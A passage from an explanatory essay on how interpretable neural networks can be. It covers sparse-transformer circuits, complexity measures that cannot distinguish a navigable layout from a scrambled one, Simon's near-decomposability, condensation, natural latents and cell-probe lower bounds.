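In a second task, the model has to decide whether to close one or two levels of nested brackets. It estimates the nesting depth by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. The full model did make these mistakes, as did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting errors on new inputs is stronger evidence of understanding than a small circuit alone.

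A small circuit for one task is far from a short explanation of the whole model. The quotation-mark circuit explains a single choice between two tokens, and the researchers had to pick the task before looking for the circuit. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only 9 of them. Gao and colleagues thought someone might find this circuit without data from the task, but that the bracket circuit would probably be difficult to find this way.

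They also checked that removing a circuit badly damages performance on its task. But fixing the units outside the circuit at their average values is a fairly weak test of whether those units matter. The circuits did not fully pass a stricter test, which replaces those units' values with ones taken from other inputs.

The later paper *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies single weights instead of circuits for chosen tasks. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. The tests included a sparse model trained on code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and a small Pythia model. Explaining weights separately does not show how they work together, since one weight can take part in several circuits and do something different in each.

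### Whether interpretability falls as capability rises

Gao and colleagues measured capability by how well a model predicted code in general. Whether more capable models had larger circuits depended on what the researchers changed.

| Change | Capability | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total number of weights | Lower | Smaller |
| More weights in total, same number of nonzero weights | Higher | Smaller |
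| More training data | Higher | Generally larger |

When the total number of weights was fixed, allowing more of them to be nonzero made the network more capable but less interpretable. Longer training generally reduced interpretability too. But enlarging the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both capability and interpretability.

That improvement is hard to explain if interpretability depends on description length alone, because the larger network has smaller circuits even though a plain list of its weights needs more bits. The list gets longer because there are more places where a nonzero weight could be. If a model has 10 million nonzero weights, and its designers make the total number of weights ten times larger without adding nonzero ones, recording the position of each nonzero weight takes about 3.3 more bits, or 33 million more bits in all.

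A developer with a fixed amount of computation must give up much capability to get a more interpretable sparse model, because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for training and use as dense models of similar capability. One reason is that current chips are designed to multiply dense blocks of numbers, not scattered nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

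The evidence therefore shows a trade-off in small models on simple tasks. It doesn't establish that more capable models must be less interpretable, or that the improvement with size would continue in much larger models. Gao and colleagues accept that such models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

Because sparse models take so much computation to train, the researchers also tried using one to explain an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate each model's internal activity into the other's. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the one for a single quotation mark, then used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. This preliminary result suggests that a dense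 network can have parts that people understand even when its weights don't show where those parts are.

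## Structure that a reader can navigate

Whether a reader can find the relevant part of a large model depends on how the model is laid out. None of the four measures reflects layout.

### A library and its mixed copy

Suppose a library holds a million entries of 1,000 random bits each, or a billion bits in all. The first 64 bits of each entry serve as its title, and the entries are stored in order of arrival. A librarian adds an index that lists the entry numbers sorted by title. A number up to a million takes 20 bits, so the index takes 20 million bits, or 2 percent of the library.

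To find an entry by title, a reader opens the index in the middle, checks the title of the entry listed there, and repeats this in the half that must contain the right entry. Each check halves the number of candidates, so about 20 are enough. The reader has to read fewer than 3,000 of the billion bits, including the final entry.

Now a program makes a mixed copy of the entries. It keeps the first entry and replaces each later entry with a comparison between it and the original entry before it, writing 0 where their bits match and 1 where they differ. The program is a few lines long and makes one pass through the library. An equally short program can undo the mixing by starting from the first entry and recovering each later entry from the one before it.

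To recover entry 500,000 from the mixed copy, a reader has to combine all of the first 500,000 blocks. If one is missing, every 1,000-bit string is equally likely to be the entry, because the entries are random. So a reader has to read half the library, on average, to recover an entry. An index wouldn't help, because knowing an entry's number doesn't reduce how many blocks the reader needs.

### Why all four measures rate the copies alike

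The mixing is a re-encoding, a reversible change of representation that a short program can carry out. Let r be the length in bits of the longer of the mixing and unmixing programs. The mixing changes each measure very little.

- **Kolmogorov complexity.** As with the encrypted telephone directory, a short program turns either copy into the other, so the two values of K differ by at most r plus a constant, perhaps a few hundred bits in a billion.
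- **Sophistication.** Take any model program for the library and add the mixing program to the end. The result is a model program for the mixed copy. It uses the same data and still halts on every input, so the curve of sophistication moves by at most a fixed number of bits in each direction.
- **Effective complexity.** Take any distribution over possible libraries and replace each library with its mixed version. The probabilities stay the same, so the entropy does too, and the description grows by about r bits. An investigator's constraints carry over in the same way.
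- **Logical depth.** A fast program for the library followed by the mixing program is a fast program for the mixed copy. The depth changes by at most the time needed for mixing or unmixing, which is seconds on a laptop, if the significance level may also shift by a fixed number of bits.

None of the four measures therefore distinguishes the navigable library from the mixed one. The time-limited versions don't either, as long as the limit leaves time for one more pass through the data. The index adds only a constant to K because a short sorting program can regenerate it, so the 20 million bits that make the library easy to use barely affect K.

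Sophistication and effective complexity are also close to zero for both copies, as they are for a record of coin flips. Under these measures, everything a reader would want from the library counts as noise.

### The case for a readable shortest description

Ruthenis expects strong compression to produce something like the indexed library. The argument in *Research Agenda* starts with how people reason about large systems. To predict how a political crisis will affect an acquaintance's job, a person can consider the world economy, then the acquaintance's company, then the job, without thinking about any other company. Ruthenis takes the success of such reasoning as evidence that people can understand the world in steps small enough for working memory.

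*Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1*, Ruthenis's first follow-up post, describes a procedure for stating shared information only once. For every group of variables, the procedure creates a new variable containing the information all its members share. It then removes from each variable anything that a larger group's variable already contains, and deletes the variables that end up empty.

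The procedure might arrange a toy shop's stock list in levels, with what all products share at the top, then what all toys share, then what all toy cars share, and the details of single items at the bottom. A reader who wants to know about one toy car needs only its own details and the levels above it. Ruthenis warns that a variable may mean little by itself, because it can be a correction to the levels above.

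Ruthenis addresses the problem of alien code by measuring length in a readable language such as Python. If Python is poorly suited to describing the world, the shortest text might first define a better language and then use that. Ruthenis expects this definition to be readable too, because a chain of short definitions would be shorter than a neural network, where every weight adds to the length. A reader could then pick any term, trace its definition back to ordinary Python, and work forward from there.

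### Where the shortest description may not be a hierarchy

A serious objection from a commenter on *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 4* is that if the laws of physics are simple, those laws and the initial state of the universe are enough to generate its whole history. Adding descriptions of cells or companies would only make the description longer. The shortest description would be a brief program that nobody could run, as with perfect chess.

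Ruthenis conceded that a preference for simplicity requires structure at only one moment, after which everything could dissolve into chaos, and awarded the commenter $20 from a fund for useful criticism. Ruthenis also proposed a way around the objection. Small errors in the initial state grow, so simulating a longer history to a fixed accuracy requires more digits of that state. Describing structures that arise later might be a shorter way to specify those digits. The commenter thought this was possible but weird.

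A limit on computing resources seems a better fix, and the commenter suggested that a limit on memory might favour descriptions with several levels. Real predictors cannot simulate the universe from its beginning, so they have to store facts about cells and companies directly. The argument for hierarchy is therefore stronger for the shortest practical description than for the shortest description of any kind.

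Another difficulty is that some information isn't contained in any single part. For example, seeing one of two random bits gives no clue to whether they differ, but seeing both determines the answer. Ruthenis calls this synergistic information and gives it its own variable, so a two-bit object is described with three bits. Ruthenis accepts that the resulting hierarchy is no longer the shortest description and has only tentative ideas for fixing this. The mixed library is an extreme case, because almost every entry exists only in the combination of many blocks.

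### Finding a translation

A readable translation can be short and still be practically impossible to find. Ruthenis argues that translating into a readable language would take a fixed amount of computation, but the theorem about interpreters limits only their length. If someone encrypted the library with a secret 256-bit key, the key and a decryption program would add at most a few thousand bits, but a reader without the key might have to try up to 2^256 keys.

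Ruthenis's plan avoids this problem by searching from the start for a description in a readable language. The search may still be infeasible. Applied literally, the procedure for building a hierarchy examines every group of variables, and 100 variables form about 10^30 groups. Ruthenis points out that human brains build such models with a reasonable amount of computation, so a more efficient method should exist. A commenter who has published on program induction, the automatic search for programs that fit data, replied that researchers in that field have suggested hierarchical representations for decades. The commenter did not see what new method would make the search succeed.

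### Whether compressed knowledge must look like noise

Wyeth draws nearly the opposite conclusion from compression. In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Wyeth imagines acquiring deep knowledge as packing a brain with what looks like white noise from the outside, though "to the right machine, it is executable noise". A short, elegant learning algorithm might therefore offer no safety advantage once it had modified itself into this form.

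Fully compressed text can have a usable layout even though, as Wyeth rightly says, it looks like noise. Without its index, the original library looks exactly as random as the mixed copy, but anyone who knows that each entry is 1,000 bits long can go straight to entry 500,000 and read it.

Full compression doesn't guarantee a convenient layout either. Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) observes that the shortest program for some data could be "an incomprehensible mess", although many people picture it as a beautiful scientific theory. Length is the only criterion, so the program may lack the indexes and summaries that readers need.

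Demski's follow-up, *Condensation and Relevance*, shows how making a code as short as possible can mix facts together. Suppose a weather record lists each day as sunny, cloudy or rainy. If half the days are sunny and the rest are split equally between cloudy and rainy, the codes 0, 10 and 11 are optimal, and each day has its own symbol. If all three are equally common, each day carries about 1.585 bits. No code that uses whole bits for each day can match that, so an optimal code has to mix several days together.

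Avoiding most of this mixing takes little extra space. Five days of weather have 3^5 = 243 possible outcomes, which fit into 8 bits. Storing the record in five-day blocks takes 1.6 bits per day, less than 1 percent above the minimum, and a reader can find the weather on any day by reading a single 8-bit block. As in the library, a text only slightly longer than the shortest one is easy to navigate. Trained networks are usually far from fully compressed, so they have room for some helpful redundancy, but training may not use the room this way.

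### Parts that interact weakly

Measuring navigability requires a different kind of quantity. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) offers an early candidate. It calls a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between groups.

Simon's example is a well-insulated building. Thick walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose the cubicles start at different temperatures. After several hours, the temperature is nearly the same throughout each room, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building has nearly the same temperature. Over a short period, each room behaves almost independently of the others. Over a long period, a room's effect on the others depends almost entirely on its average temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough to track how heat moves between rooms.

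One can test for this property by making a table of how strongly each part affects each other part, then looking for a grouping in which parts in different groups affect each other only weakly. The weaker those effects have to be, the fewer systems qualify. An interpretability researcher could make such a table for the units of a network and, if it showed nearly independent groups, study one group at a time using only a summary of the others.

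Simon argues that such systems are a tiny fraction of all conceivable ones but common in nature. He compares two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. One builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, while the other has to start over after every interruption. With a 1 percent chance of interruption as each part is added, the second watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. Complex things that form gradually are therefore likely to consist of stable smaller things.

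This argument gives little reason to expect the same of neural networks, because training adjusts all the weights together and can resume after an interruption without losing anything. Simon also points out that systems without a hierarchy may largely escape our observation and understanding, which would make the systems that science has explained a biased sample.

A related approach measures how much information two parts share:

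I(A;B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A,B),

where H is entropy. This is zero when the parts are independent. But it fails on the library. Any two entries of the original share no information, and neither do any two blocks of the mixed copy. Both copies consist of perfectly independent parts, yet only one is any use to someone looking for a particular entry. A measure of navigability therefore has to take account of the questions a reader will ask.

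### How much text a question requires

Demski's review explains condensation, a theory by Sam Eisenstat that includes those questions. Imagine an information desk where clerks answer questions from a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it is relevant to. When a visitor asks one or more questions, a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag, and the score is the total amount of text fetched. A lower score is better, and on average it can't be lower than the information in the answers.

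The ideal score for a request to see one numbered library entry is 1,000 bits. The original library achieves this if each entry has its own notebook. The mixed copy averages about 500 million bits.

Visitors may ask several questions at once, which creates an incentive to store shared knowledge separately. For example, fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations. Repeating them in both notebooks would increase the score for a visitor who asks about both subjects, so they belong in a third notebook tagged for both.

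*A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents*, a forum post from 2026, compares several ways to model 36 points on a plane that form four clusters, which are grouped into two pairs. One model predicts each point from all the earlier ones. Another feeds a single block of random numbers into a neural network, which produces all the points at once. A third has separate variables for the centres of the clusters and of the pairs. All three can describe the same probability distribution. But the first two score poorly on most questions about a few points, because they need information about many other points. The third is close to ideal on most of these questions.

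The score depends on which questions people ask. An index by title is useless to someone who wants every entry that ends in a certain pattern. A second index would add 2 percent to the size of the library, and 50 indexes would double it. If storage didn't matter, someone could write the answer to each question in a separate notebook, so Demski suggests that a better theory might weigh storage against retrieval. Demski also notes that condensation doesn't account for how long a clerk has to think, and that some data can't be arranged to come close to the ideal score.

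### Concepts that two models must share

Even a well-organised model may use concepts that its readers don't have. Eisenstat proved that two nearly ideal condensations for the same questions have roughly corresponding variables. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, study a simpler case of the same problem. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it meets two conditions:

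- **Mediation:** once we know the latent, the observed parts are independent of one another.
- **Redundancy:** each part alone is enough to determine the latent.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an example. We can measure it from any large chunk of the gas, and once we know it, learning the details of one chunk doesn't help us predict the details of a distant one.

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two chunks of gas but explain them with different latents. Alice uses temperature, while Bob may use any latent that makes the chunks independent. Bob's latent must then include whatever the chunks have in common. Each chunk reveals the temperature, so Bob's latent must determine it. Temperature is therefore a function of Bob's latent, even if Bob has never heard of it.

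Natural latents are also the only latents with this guarantee. Bob could use the whole state of the first chunk as his latent, since the chunks are independent once it is known. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must then be a function of the first chunk alone. The same argument applies to the second chunk, so Alice's latent must meet the redundancy condition. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the results hold approximately when the conditions are approximately met.

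If the conditions held for an important human concept, an AI that made the same predictions about the relevant observations would have to contain that concept in some form. But the theorem doesn't limit the time needed to extract it. Bob could encrypt the temperature, and it would still be a function of his latent. Natural latents also don't always exist. The library is easy to navigate, but its entries have nothing in common, so their only natural latent is a constant.

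### Counting the memory cells a question requires

The cell-probe model from computer science provides a measure of navigability that allows for every possible layout. It divides a computer's memory into small cells and counts only the cells read to answer a question, ignoring all other computation. *An Ω((log n/log log n)²) Cell-Probe Lower Bound for Dynamic Boolean Data Structures* (2026) notes that a lower bound in this model therefore applies to any realistic computer. It would apply to a human reader too, since no amount of intelligence can replace information the reader hasn't seen.

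A counting argument shows that some problems have no compact navigable form. Suppose the stored data are n = 1 billion bits long and there are m = 1 trillion yes/no questions about them. A problem specifies the right answer to every question for each of the 2^n possible values of the data, so defining a problem takes m × 2^n bits.

A scheme for answering the questions has a layout and a reading procedure for each question. The layout specifies what to store in S bits of memory for each possible content, which takes S × 2^n bits to define. A procedure that reads at most b bits needs about 2^b bits to define, apart from a small factor, because it must give an answer for every pattern it may find. If the schemes are to cover all problems, it must be true that

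S × 2^n + m × 2^b ≥ m × 2^n, approximately.

If S is less than half of m, b must be nearly as large as n. So for most problems, a scheme must either use at least 500 billion bits, half as much as a table of all the answers, or read nearly the whole billion bits for some question. *Static Data Structure Lower Bounds Imply Rigidity* (2018) gives a general version, in which most problems require either a reading time of at least n^0.99 or memory of at least m^0.99.

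A proof of this kind for a particular model's behaviour would show that the behaviour is uninterpretable, in the sense that a reader couldn't navigate any compact version of it. Re-encoding wouldn't help, because the bound covers all layouts. Such a proof is possible in principle, though none of the four complexity measures could provide it.

Strong bounds for specific problems have been very hard to prove. When the data don't change and memory is proportional to the size of the data, the highest bound known in 2018 for an explicitly defined problem grew only as fast as log n. For a billion bits, log₂ n is about 30, close to the number of look-ups in the library's index. The 2018 paper shows that even a slightly faster-growing bound, for a restricted class of schemes, would imply progress on a difficult question about matrices. *Recent Progress on Matrix Rigidity* (2020) also describes proving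 stronger bounds as a considerable challenge.

The record is somewhat higher for data that change. The March 2026 paper proves a bound that grows as (log n/log log n)² for a problem in which a computer stores many sets, then receives another set and must say whether it shares an odd number of members with one of the stored sets. In November, *Amortized Cell-Probe Lower Bounds for Dynamic Boolean Problems* (2026) proved a bound of the same size for the average number of memory accesses across updates and questions, in a related problem where the computer may sometimes give a wrong answer. When n is a billion, the formula gives about 37, ignoring constant factors, so these bounds are far too small to rule out a usable explanation.

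Much larger bounds exist for restricted layouts. *Equivalence of Systematic Linear Data Structures and Matrix Rigidity* (2019) considers a square table of n bits. Each question selects some rows and columns and asks whether the number of 1s where they cross is odd. The layout must store the table unchanged, with r extra bits allowed, and every calculation must add bits and keep only whether the total is odd or even. Some question then takes at least about n^(3/2)/r steps, up to a constant factor. For a billion bits and the library's allowance of 2 percent extra, that is about 1.6 million steps.

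### What is known about real-world prediction

Nobody has proved that predicting text, or any other large part of the real world, requires a model that readers can't navigate. A dense language model uses nearly all its weights to produce each token, but this shows only that its present layout is hard to navigate. A different layout might allow the same predictions with much less reading. Mixture-of-experts models already use only a fraction of their weights for each token, though that fraction can still be billions of weights.

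Some evidence suggests that useful concepts are widely shared. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have a good idea of what a word could refer to. They also cite research suggesting that different neural networks form similar internal representations. This makes it more likely that a machine's model contains concepts people recognise, but it doesn't show that a reader could find them all or that they would cover everything important in the model.

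Uncertainty about the world also limits how badly an accurate predictor's knowledge can be mixed. Suppose an answer depends on whether an odd number of 1,000 facts are true, and a model is right about each fact 99 percent of the time, independently of the others. Its answer would be hardly better than a coin flip, because any odd number of errors would reverse it. A model that predicts well from uncertain facts can't rely on combinations like this one, in which every fact can reverse the answer.

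Many predictions combine a large number of weak clues, as when someone judges the mood at a party. If an answer depends on the average of a million yes/no clues of equal weight, a random sample of 10,000 will usually estimate that average to within one percentage point, so a reader could get a good approximate answer from 1 percent of the clues. But sampling can miss a rare clue that matters a lot, and it doesn't help in exact subjects such as software and cryptography, where a single bit can change the result.

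Even if a navigable form exists, ordinary training does little to favor it. Training rewards accurate predictions, so two networks that make identical predictions score equally well, even if one is much harder to read. Developers can add a preference for readable structure, as in the experiments with sparse networks, but those networks needed far more computation to reach the same ability.
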